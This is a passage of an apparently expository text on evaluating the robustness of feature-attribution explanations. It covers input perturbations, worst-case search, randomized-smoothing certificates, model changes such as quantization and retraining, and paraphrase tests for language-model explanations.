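
Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, do alter the input. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

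ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

where the drift Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small random changes. The index runs from 0 to 1, and high is good. Other versions of it replace the noise with duplicated features, later checkpoints of the model or successive moments in a time series. The team estimated the drift from 500 random samples and repeated the experiments with 10 random seeds.

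The index does not subtract a repeat-run baseline. In the example with 10 features, the measured change of 0.25 gives an index of 0.80, while the corrected change of 0.11 gives 0.90. The effect can be large. One of the team's controls is a method that returns random scores, so all of its drift under noise was repeat-run variation. On recordings of brain activity, that drift was 7.07, which gives an index of 0.12.

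The other published figures are hard to interpret. On the same recordings, the table of drifts lists 0.9968 for integrated gradients, 0.9976 for DeepLIFT (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and 0.9964 for a method that shuffles features. These entries may be index values instead of drifts, because such different methods are unlikely to drift by almost the same amount, and the paper elsewhere reports an index of 0.9921 for integrated gradients on small photographs. If they are index values, the methods were almost perfectly stable, whereas if they are drifts, all three methods have an index of about 0.50. The table also contains a negative drift for SHAP, which is impossible for an average of distances, and in the test over time it lists the random method as having the lowest drift of any method with a measured value.

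The definition is still usable, but it has two limits. The index is an average, so rare jumps barely change it. A constant explanation also has an index of exactly 1, as Sengupta and colleagues confirmed by including one.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

With a maximum, the danger is the opposite, because the tester may never try the input that would reveal the problem. Each CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features. Suppose the explanation changes only when the picture moves in one direction. A random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018 along it. A random step therefore typically changes the explanation by about 2 per cent as much as a step of the same size in the worst direction.

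Drawing more samples hardly helps. The best of a thousand random directions typically has a component of about 0.06 along the most sensitive direction, and the best of a million about 0.09. The chance that a single draw reaches 0.5 is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰. Real networks are usually sensitive in more than one direction, which makes the search easier. If 100 directions were equally bad, a random step would typically have a component of 0.18 in the space they span, but the tester does not know in advance how many such directions there are.

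An evaluator can use earlier results to guide the search for worst cases. Bayesian optimization does this by fitting a statistical model to the inputs tried so far. Gradient search repeatedly calculates the direction in which the explanation changes fastest and takes a small step that way.

| Search | Typical cost | Requires | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 50 to several hundred explanations | Only the ability to run the method | Bad cases in rare directions |
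| Bayesian optimization | 40 to 200 explanations in the experiments of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, plus the fitting | Only the ability to run the method | Most of the space when there are many features, and narrow jumps between the points tried |
| Gradient search | Several hundred steps, each costing more than one explanation | The model's weights and a differentiable method | Worse cases that do not lie uphill from the starting point |

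For a tabular model with 10 features and LIME explanations, Bayesian optimization is a sensible choice. For a picture with 3,072 features, 200 trials are too few to change each value once, so gradient search is much better if the method allows it. But a 300-step search with integrated gradients computed from 100 points takes 30,000 gradient calculations per picture, and the tester must also differentiate each of them.

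Gradient search is especially difficult on ReLU networks. Around an applicant at (0.52, 0.48), the gradient of the max function is constant, so it doesn't indicate the direction of the crease. Researchers therefore search on a smoothed version of the network and then check the result on the original.

A tester can check any search method by running it on a function whose answer is known. For example, the gradient of the max function at (0.52, 0.48) has a local Lipschitz value of 50 within a radius of 0.05, so a search that returns only 20 is too weak. The tester can also double the number of trials and start from several points. If the score keeps rising, the search has not reached the maximum.

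With a randomized method, the search can also end at an input where the noise happened to be large. The tester should rerun the method with new random seeds on the original input and the worst neighbour she found, and use the average of the new runs. If the difference shrinks to the repeat-run baseline, the larger difference came from random variation rather than an unstable explanation.

### Kinks and curvature

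*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) was among the first large searches for unstable explanations of image classifiers. It applied a gradient search with 300 steps to 512 photographs that a network classified correctly, limiting how much any pixel could change. The baseline changed each pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a random direction. For the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the search found pictures that looked the same and kept their label but had very different importance scores. Explanations that name the most influential training examples were also vulnerable.

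Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to kinks in the model, like the one in the max function. A large network has many kinks, so an input is more likely to be near one.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) set a harder test in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. For 100 randomly selected pictures and each of six explanation methods, they searched for a barely visible alteration that would make a picture's heatmap resemble that of an unrelated picture. The new heatmaps closely resembled their targets, the predicted classes did not change, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. This is strong evidence that most pictures have nearly identical versions with very different heatmaps. Neither experiment measured how often a scratch on a lens or a change of file format would produce such a version.

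The same paper explains why the output can stay constant while the explanation changes. Contour lines connect inputs with the same output, so moving along one leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour line, so it turns wherever the line bends. For the max function, the contour line for an output of 0.52 has a right-angled corner at (0.52, 0.52), where the gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

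Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a theorem about smooth networks. They replace each ReLU unit with the softplus function, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the kink and comes closer to ReLU as β grows. If p and p′ are nearby inputs with the same output, and n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then

‖n(p) − n(p′)‖ ≤ λ × D(p, p′) ≤ β × C × D(p, p′)

Here λ is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood, D is the distance measured along the contour, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient does not get too close to zero and that the contour does not break into separate pieces within the neighbourhood.

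For the max function with its kink rounded off in this way, the maximum curvature is 0.71 × β. A step of 0.001 along the contour can therefore change n by at most about 0.07 when β = 100, and 0.0007 when β = 1. The theorem also shows why two inputs that are close in a straight line can have very different explanations, because the distance between them along a strongly curved contour may be much longer.

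As a remedy, Dombrowski's team compute the explanation from a copy of the network with softplus units and a β of around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. In their experiments, this largely restored the original heatmaps and made new bad cases harder to find. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 gradient calculations instead of one. For a network with a single layer, the team prove that the two techniques are equivalent if SmoothGrad uses a suitable noise distribution. But smoothing can reduce fidelity. With β = 1, the explanation for an applicant at (0.90, 0.10) would be (0.69, 0.31), although the lending rule ignores her savings.

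Researchers still treat curvature as the main cause of instability in gradient-based explanations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce it during training. Attention-based explanations use the weights with which a transformer network combines parts of its input. For these, the paper finds that what matters is not curvature but the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the network spreads its attention.

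### What randomized smoothing proves

Failing to find a nearby input with a very different explanation does not prove that none exists. Proving this requires an upper limit on how much the explanation can change across all inputs within the radius. Interval arithmetic gives such limits for the gradient of a network whose weights are known. Randomized smoothing works for any explanation method, including LIME, because it only requires running the method on noisy copies of the input.

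Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to each pixel of a heatmap:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every pixel value, and compute a heatmap for each copy.
2. In each heatmap, label the top K per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Count the labels for each pixel. Keep the more frequent label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies would give it. Otherwise give the pixel no label.
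4. Calculate the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the noise, τ is the required share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Here R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10.

The last step works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If someone alters the picture slightly, the cloud moves with it, but its new position mostly overlaps the old one. The share of copies in which a pixel is labelled "important" can therefore fall only by a limited amount. If the share was 75 per cent, then after a change of length s it is at least Φ(0.674 − s/0.15). This lower bound is 63 per cent for a change of 0.05 and 50 per cent at the certified radius, so "important" remains the majority label within the radius. If the tester repeated the whole procedure on the altered picture, the pixel might lose its label, but it could not become "unimportant" except through sampling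 error.

The guarantee assumes little about the network, but it is narrow. It applies to the majority labels over noisy copies, not to the original importance scores. It holds whether or not the prediction changes, so it does not show that the explanation is right for the altered picture. It also covers only changes up to a straight-line distance of 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, as in an ordinary digital picture, that distance is enough to change about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one step each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the picture about 190 times as far.

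### How loose the certificates are

The max function helps explain why a certified radius can be smaller than the true safe distance. If the label is the more important feature and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 61 per cent of noisy copies of an applicant at (0.52, 0.48) fall on the side where income matters. The formula gives a radius of 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.61) = 0.028, which is her distance from the crease. The radius is exact here because the boundary between the labels is a straight line, the worst case the formula allows for. With a curved boundary, the true safe distance can be larger.

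Sampling reduces the radius that can be certified. With 100 copies, a count of 61 does not show with 99.9 per cent confidence that income has a majority, so this applicant gets no certificate. Another applicant, at (0.90, 0.10), is 0.57 from the crease. All 100 of her copies agree, but this shows only that the true share is above 93 per cent, so her certified radius is 0.15. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.32.

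The same limit appears in Anani's experiments. When the team raised the required share from 75 to 95 per cent, every method certified no pixels. This was inevitable with 100 copies, because even if the true share were only 95 per cent, all 100 would agree 0.6 per cent of the time, which is above the test's limit of 0.1 per cent. More copies would solve the problem, but some methods would need a lot of computation. RISE uses 6,000 random masks for one heatmap, so 100 copies already take 600,000 runs of the network.

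Anani's team compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. For input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The gradient, integrated gradients and the other methods that work backwards through the network had close to 0 per cent certified. All the methods did better when they explained the network's last spatial layer, which gives coarser heatmaps. At that layer, the gradient had one of the highest shares in the convolutional networks, but this was because it produced almost the same grid pattern for every picture.

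The share of certified pixels can also mislead because a method that returns a random heatmap each time can get a perfect score. Suppose only the top 5 per cent of pixels count as important. Every pixel is then unimportant in 95 per cent of the copies, well above the required 75 per cent, so with enough copies the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. The tester should therefore check how many pixels the procedure certifies as important.

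Earlier certificates gave one limit for the whole heatmap, and some were of little use. According to *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), the limit from one general smoothing method was too loose to be meaningful for feature attributions. The choice of distance can also make a certificate useless. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) studies explanations that rank training examples by their influence. With ordinary straight-line distance, it could certify the order of 0 per cent of the pairs, because that distance weights all directions equally, including those in which the data hardly vary and the influence scores are extremely sensitive. The paper instead uses a distance based on how the model's features vary.

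### A guarantee about predictions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" differently, to mean that a model's prediction stays the same when it is shown more features. They keep the top 25 per cent of features, hide the rest from the model and note its prediction. Then they reveal up to r more features, chosen at random. The stability rate is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged, so a higher rate is better. In one example, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the model to recognize a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

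This tests whether the selected features are enough to settle the prediction, and not whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The statistics are useful for continuity all the same. To estimate any such rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, the tester needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random samples. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 150, however many features there are. A tester could use the same formula to estimate how often noise changes an applicant's main reason for rejection.

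Older certificates for this property guarantee that adding any set of up to r features won't change the prediction. They rely on averaging the model's predictions over inputs with randomly hidden features, and hiding more features allows a larger r. But even with three quarters of the features hidden, r is at most 2, while a photograph has 196 patches, and hiding that many features makes the model less accurate. Jin's estimates remain informative when r is much larger. By these estimates, LIME and SHAP were more stable than the gradient-based methods on images, but the methods were hard to tell apart on short texts.

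Sampling supports a weaker claim than checking every addition. Jin and colleagues also certify what they call hard stability, which requires all the sampled additions to leave the prediction unchanged. At the same settings, 22 samples are enough, but they show only with 90 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of additions would change the prediction. If one addition in a thousand did so, even 150 samples would miss it 86 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues say their guarantees are statistical and may be insufficient where the stakes are high and someone may be looking for an exception.

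### Average, worst-case and certified claims

Words such as "reliable", "robust" and "guaranteed" can therefore refer to very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What follows for a particular small change |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | Random changes, with the repeat-run baseline subtracted | The explanation usually changes by about this much, but it may change far more |
| Worst case found | A search, confirmed with new random seeds | At least one change is this bad, and others may be worse |
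| Certified | A proof that covers every change within the radius | The stated property holds, often only for a smoothed explanation |

Jin's stability rate describes the average case, with a known margin of error, although Jin et al. call it a guarantee. Anani's certificate covers every small change to the image, with a 0.1 per cent allowance for sampling error.

A hospital that worries about ordinary differences between scans mainly needs the average change in the explanation and the share of large changes. If someone could profit from altering an input, the tester needs a search or a certificate, and preferably both, because a search gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the main reason, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For the applicant at (0.90, 0.10), the certificate from 100 copies shows that income remains her main reason for any change up to 0.15. A good search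 finds that savings take over at 0.57. The tester does not know what happens between those two distances until she draws more copies.

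## Changing the model instead of the input

The tests so far keep the model fixed and alter the input, so they miss instability that comes from changing the model. For example, the linear lending model 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ has a gradient of (0.6, 0.4) for every applicant, and altering an applicant's figures never changes it. But if the bank retrains the model with a different random seed, it might get 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂. Every applicant's most important feature would then be savings instead of income, even though their finances hadn't changed.

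The tester keeps the input x fixed and compares the explanations e(f, x) and e(f′, x), where f is the original model and f′ is the altered one. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) adds the condition that f′ should predict about as well as f. The expected result depends on what the tester alters.

| Change to the model | Expected result |
|---|---|
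| A rewrite or re-encoding that keeps every output | The explanation stays exactly the same |
| A small change to the weights, such as noise or rounding | The explanation changes little, unless the model's behaviour near the input changes |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The explanation changes as far as the model's reliance on features changes |
| Removing the top feature and retraining | The other features keep their order, unless one of them takes over from the removed feature |

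In the parameter randomization test, which replaces the learned weights with random ones, the explanation ought to change.

### The shift test

Changes that keep every output have a great advantage. The correct difference between the two explanations is zero, so the tester needs no threshold.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built such a test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by adding a constant to the inputs, a routine step in preparing data. Suppose a model has weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0, so f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and the gradient and gradient times input are both (2, −1).

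Now add 3 to both features, which makes the input (4, 4). To compensate, the tester subtracts the effect of the shift from the bias:

new bias = 0 − (2 × 3 − 1 × 3) = −3

The output is 2 × 4 − 4 − 3 = 1, as before, and the gradient is still (2, −1). But gradient times input is now (8, −4), even though only the way the case is recorded has changed, as when a laboratory switches from Celsius to kelvin.

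Changing the input would not have revealed this. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes gradient times input by (0.2, 0) in both encodings, so the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are the same before and after the shift.

Kindermans's team ran the test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, with adjusted biases. The gradient gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but gradient times input did not. SmoothGrad passed if the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise. Integrated gradients passed with one baseline and failed with another.

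The best objection to the test also concerns the baseline. In the example, integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) changes from (2, −1) to (8, −4). But the shift moves the original zero point to (3, 3), and with that baseline the attributions are (2, −1) again. In the digit experiment, zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. A tester who leaves the baseline at zero therefore compares the digit with a black picture the first time and a white one the second, and should get different attributions.

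So a method's baseline should shift with the data. If the input x and the baseline b both move by m, the shift cancels, because (x + m) − (b + m) = x − b. Gradient times input cannot be fixed this way because its baseline is always zero.

The reply is right, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a uniform picture with the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the baseline. It changed with the data under a constant shift, but failed when they added a chequered pattern, because a uniform picture cannot match one. Normalizing the data first would undo the shifts they tried, though they warn that it would not undo every transformation.

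Changing the units instead reverses the result. If x₁ goes from 1 to 10 and its weight from 2 to 0.2, its gradient times input stays at 2, but its gradient falls from 2 to 0.2. The gradient should fall because it is a rate per unit, so the tester has to convert the units before comparing the two explanations.

### Rewriting the network

A tester can also change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Sundararajan and colleagues require explanations to be identical for any two networks that give the same output for every input, and call this implementation invariance. The gradient and integrated gradients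 satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function, because it passes the score back through the individual units. For example, a network could compute f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ as (x₁ + 9x₂) − 9x₂. For the input (1, 1), the two hidden values are 10 and 9, and the output is 1. One common version of the method follows only positive contributions, so it gives the whole score to the first hidden unit. That unit then passes a tenth to x₁ and nine tenths to x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used a similar rewrite on an image classifier, and nearly all the importance moved to parts of the picture that could not affect the output.

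*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) responds that such methods depend on the network's structure by design, and that researchers can first rewrite the network in a standard form. In the example, multiplying out the two steps gives x₁ again, which is easy because both steps are linear. Redundant parts are harder to find and remove when there are ReLU units between the layers.

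Some methods use the gradient with respect to the weights for tasks such as estimating which training examples influenced a prediction. Rewriting the model can change this gradient without changing the gradient with respect to the input. If a ReLU unit's incoming weight goes from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1, the gradient for the incoming weight falls to a tenth of its original value. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses this to test whether conclusions drawn from such gradients still hold after a rewrite.

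### Noise and rounding

The simplest way to alter the function is to add a little random noise to the weights. Suppose a small network computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the two weights inside the ReLU unit. For an applicant at (0.51, 0.50), the unit switches off in about 24 per cent of the noisy models. Her gradient then jumps from roughly (1, 0) to (0, 1), while her score typically changes by only about 0.01. Moving the crease past the applicant has much the same effect as moving her across it, so weight noise is useful when the inputs are categories and can't be changed by small amounts.

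Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, added noise to one layer at a time in networks trained on credit and income data, and found that the effect depended critically on which layer they chose. A tester should therefore report the layer as well as the amount of noise. Ley's team used the noise mainly to make the explanations of separately trained networks more alike, which they did by averaging many noisy copies of each network instead of training more networks.

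This kind of noise seldom occurs in use, but developers often round a network's weights to run it on a phone. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 leaves 256 or 16 possible values. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers that told pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles, then correlated the heatmaps of the rounded networks with those of the originals. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

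| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitive in accuracy at 8 bits, but its LIME explanations had little in common with the original ones, which checking accuracy alone would not have revealed. LIME's random sampling probably does not account for most of the difference, since the same procedure gave 0.987 for DenseNet161. But sampling noise matters more when a network responds weakly to individual patches, so the tester should still measure how much explanations vary between repeated runs on the same model.

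Rounding also affects explanations that describe a language model by its internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers treat as units of meaning. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that these features degrade gradually. At 6 bits, 48.7 per cent of the features in the small model Gemma-2-2B were degraded, meaning that they still resembled the originals but too weakly to count as the same features.

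### Retraining and fine-tuning

Retraining is a larger change, because the new weights may have nothing in common with the old ones. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) introduced an early set of measures in *How Good is your Explanation?* They divided the training images into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the explanation from the network that had not seen it with the explanations from the others. They measured the distance between two explanations as 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

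Their first measure, mean generalizability, uses only pairs of networks that both classified the image correctly:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance)

Higher scores are better. With this distance the score cannot fall below 0.5, but the published ImageNet table gives 0.40 for the gradient, so the table must use a different scaling. Fel and colleagues point out that the measure also favours methods that multiply by the input. With these methods, both explanations contain the same input as a factor, so they look alike even if the gradients differ.

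The second measure, relative consistency, also uses pairs in which only one network was right. Their explanations should differ because the networks reached different conclusions. The score is 1 if a single cutoff on the distance between explanations perfectly separates these pairs from the pairs in which both networks were right, and 0 if no cutoff separates them better than chance. A method that always returns the same explanation gets a perfect score on the first measure but cannot do well on the second.

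Fel's team used the second measure to compare ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, switching to 1-Lipschitz networks raised the gradient's score from 0.15 to 0.81 and RISE's from 0.52 to 0.84, at similar accuracy, but lowered Grad-CAM++'s from 0.49 to 0.24. The choice of network strongly affected the scores of most methods, so an unstable explanation may be easier to fix by training a different model than by changing the explanation method.

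Comparing five networks that differ in their training data cannot reveal which part of training causes the instability. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source and another 100 in which all three varied. They compared only networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input, and measured how many of their most important features the networks shared.

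On tabular data, different initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Overlap was higher when networks differed only in data order or dropout. The differences were smaller on images, but the reason is unclear because the study used one type of network for tables and another for images. Predictions also varied. CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 86 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a point or less, but on up to about half of the test images at least two networks of similar accuracy disagreed about the class.

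Researchers have found the same with text. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned a French language model with different random seeds to classify news articles. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations even when they made the same prediction about a text. A simpler model based on linguistic features did not have this problem, but was less accurate. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) has a design worth copying, in which 200 models are fine-tuned per dataset and only those whose accuracy does not differ significantly are kept. It then selects the texts on which all the remaining models agree and explains their predictions with a method that gives the same result every time it is run.

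A tester can also compare successive versions of one model. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, it ranked the words of 500 fixed examples by importance, and it defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation with the previous epoch. The paper reports that explanations settled at epoch 3 in every setting, but its rule would give that answer whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs produce four drift values, and the threshold is their median. If the values fall steadily, the median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4. The rule finds the first two consecutive epochs whose average drift is no higher than the threshold and picks the earlier one, which in this case is always epoch 3.

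### Why a changed explanation can be right

Sengupta and colleagues require explanations to stay stable when a bank retrains its model and the predictions hardly change. This requirement is too strict if the new model uses different features to make the same predictions.

Suppose that past applicants' savings always equalled their income on the lender's scale. For each past applicant, the rules 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ then give the same score, so it is a matter of chance which one training produces. Their gradients differ, and each is correct for its own rule. If an applicant at (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.1 to her savings, her score rises by 0.04 under the first rule and by 0.06 under the second.

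Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It matters most when people use explanations to learn about the world. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites cancer research in which different types of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. A biologist who looked at only one classifier might spend years studying genes that another would rank low.

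Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model's reliance on the features, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. To see why, suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Only leaving the two features tied avoids this conflict, and then the ranking is incomplete.

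Caraker's team found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. These were rankings of average importance over many cases, and an individual applicant's explanation may vary more or less. Their remedy is to average the importance scores of several models and report a tie when the difference is too uncertain. The number of models needed is

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores and σ is its standard deviation from model to model. If Δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, the bank needs 11 models. If the differences are normally distributed, this leaves a 5 per cent chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order.

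Averaging explanations across models gives a stable result, but the average may not accurately describe any of the models. An applicant rejected by one model wants to know why that model rejected her. The bank can avoid this problem by also averaging the models' predictions and using the result to make its decisions. Apicella's team recommends reporting how much the models disagree along with any averaged explanation.

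The tester can tell a correct change in the explanation from a faulty one by altering the feature whose importance changed and running both models. If the explanation gives savings more importance in the new model, that model's score should respond more strongly to savings than the old model's does. *Delta-Audit* (2025) develops this idea by comparing changes in feature attributions between two versions of a model with changes in their behaviour.

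A change in explanations can be a useful warning, even when it would count as a defect under a stability score. In Dhayalkar's second experiment, 80 per cent of the training texts contained an added marker that gave away the correct label. The explanations assigned a growing share of importance to the marker, while accuracy on texts without markers stayed fairly high. At epoch 3, this accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower than in the runs without markers, which suggests that the models had come to depend on the markers.

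People can also deliberately alter a model so that its explanations become misleading while its predictions stay the same.

### Removing the top feature

Salih and colleagues' normalized movement rate measures how much a feature ranking depends on correlated features. The tester ranks the features, removes the top one, retrains the model and ranks the rest again. She divides the number of places the remaining features moved by the largest movement possible, then repeats the procedure with the next top feature. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024), a value near 0 means the order hardly changes and a value near 1 means it changes massively.

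Suppose a model ranks income first, then debts, age and savings. Savings come last only because income already supplies the same information. When the model is retrained without income, it relies on savings, and the order becomes savings, debts, age. Among the remaining features, savings have moved up two places, and debts and age have each moved down one. These moves total four places, the maximum for three features, so the rate for this step is 1.

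The explanation method has made no error here, because the new model does rely on savings. A high rate is therefore better evidence of correlated features than of a bad method, and *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) describes the measure as a way to diagnose this problem. A low rate does not rule out correlated features. If the original order had been income, savings, debts, age, removing income would leave the others in the same order and the rate would be 0, however closely income and savings were related.

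Accuracy can show that features are redundant when their ranks don't. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) repeatedly removed the top feature from a simulated dataset with many correlated features. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was unchanged at 0.7899 after the first two removals and fell to 0.7539 only after the third. Other features had evidently made up for the loss of the first two.

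The rate can still help compare methods on the same data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (2024) found that the rankings of a method designed for correlated features changed less than SHAP's. But retraining alone can reorder features, so the tester should retrain several times without removing anything and use the resulting changes in ranking as a baseline. If the features are strongly correlated, she could first replace them with uncorrelated combinations, which makes the rankings more stable. The bank would then have to explain to an applicant what a combination of income, savings and debts means.

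### When model changes are worth the cost

The shift test needs one extra explanation per case and no training, so anyone with access to the weights can run it. Adding noise to the weights or rounding them also needs no training. A developer who plans to release a rounded model should test explanations on that version, because it is the one people will use. For fine-tuning, the tester can compare saved checkpoints, which takes little more computation than producing the explanations.

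Retraining a model takes much more computing time than perturbing its input. Caraker and colleagues recommend training 5 models to detect unstable rankings and at least 25 to average them. If a credit model trains in ten minutes, 25 models take about four hours, which is little time for a bank that retrains regularly and has to give rejected applicants reasons. Scientists who want to draw conclusions about genes from a model's explanations should also train several models, since the result may otherwise depend on a random seed.

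If a network takes weeks to train, training even five copies may be impractical. Adding noise to the weights is a poor substitute because it produces only models close to the original. Developers can still retrain a smaller version or fine-tune the last stage with several seeds, but neither method measures how much the full model would vary. Someone debugging a single model that will not be retrained doesn't need these tests, because the explanation only has to be right about that model.

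## Testing explanations of language models

The input to a language model is text, so a tester cannot add 0.01 to it as she could to an applicant's income. She has to reword the prompt and judge whether it still means the same thing. Explanations of language models also come in several forms, and each needs its own kind of comparison.

| Explanation | What it contains | How to compare two of them |
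|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | A score for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit | Match up corresponding words, then compare their scores |
| Written rationale | Reasons that the model itself gives in ordinary language | Compare the reasons, whatever the wording |
| Internal concepts | The features that are active inside the model while it reads the text | Count the features that are active both times |
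| Circuit | The subset of the model's components and connections credited with a behaviour | Count the shared components or connections |

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Testers usually change the input by paraphrasing it, substituting synonyms, reordering the answer options, or adding sentences irrelevant to the question. DFKI also mentions adding noise to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Testers can make this noise as small as they like, but the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type.

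Even a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in a product review removes a hint of poor quality, so the explanation may change for a good reason. It also helps to change one thing at a time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased test questions but kept the answer options in their original order, so that only the wording of the question differed.

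Another language model can write the paraphrases, but someone has to check them. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, reviewed the 300 paraphrases by hand and kept 295.

A good paraphrase can still change the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little between paraphrases, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23 per cent in the worst cases. The tester should analyse the pairs with different answers separately and report how many there were.

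Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which such requests worsened a model's predictions. If a bank's system normally returns only a decision, the tester should check that the decision stays the same when she also asks for reasons.

Rationales can also differ by chance, even when the prompt stays the same, because a language model usually draws each next token at random from a list of likely ones. The tester can isolate the effect of the paraphrase by making the model always take the most likely token. Or she can sample many responses to each prompt, which is closer to what users see, and compare the variation between prompts with the variation between repeated runs. Reusing the random seed works for LIME but helps little here, because once the two responses differ by a single word, the model is continuing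 two different texts.

### Matching up the tokens

A paraphrase can split, merge or reorder words, so comparing attribution scores position by position makes no sense. Suppose a model labels the sentence "I did not like the plot" as negative, and the attribution scores are 0.02 for "did", 0.50 for "not" and −0.20 for "like". In the paraphrase "I disliked the plot", the word "disliked" replaces all three and scores 0.33. The three original scores add up to 0.32, so the explanation has hardly changed.

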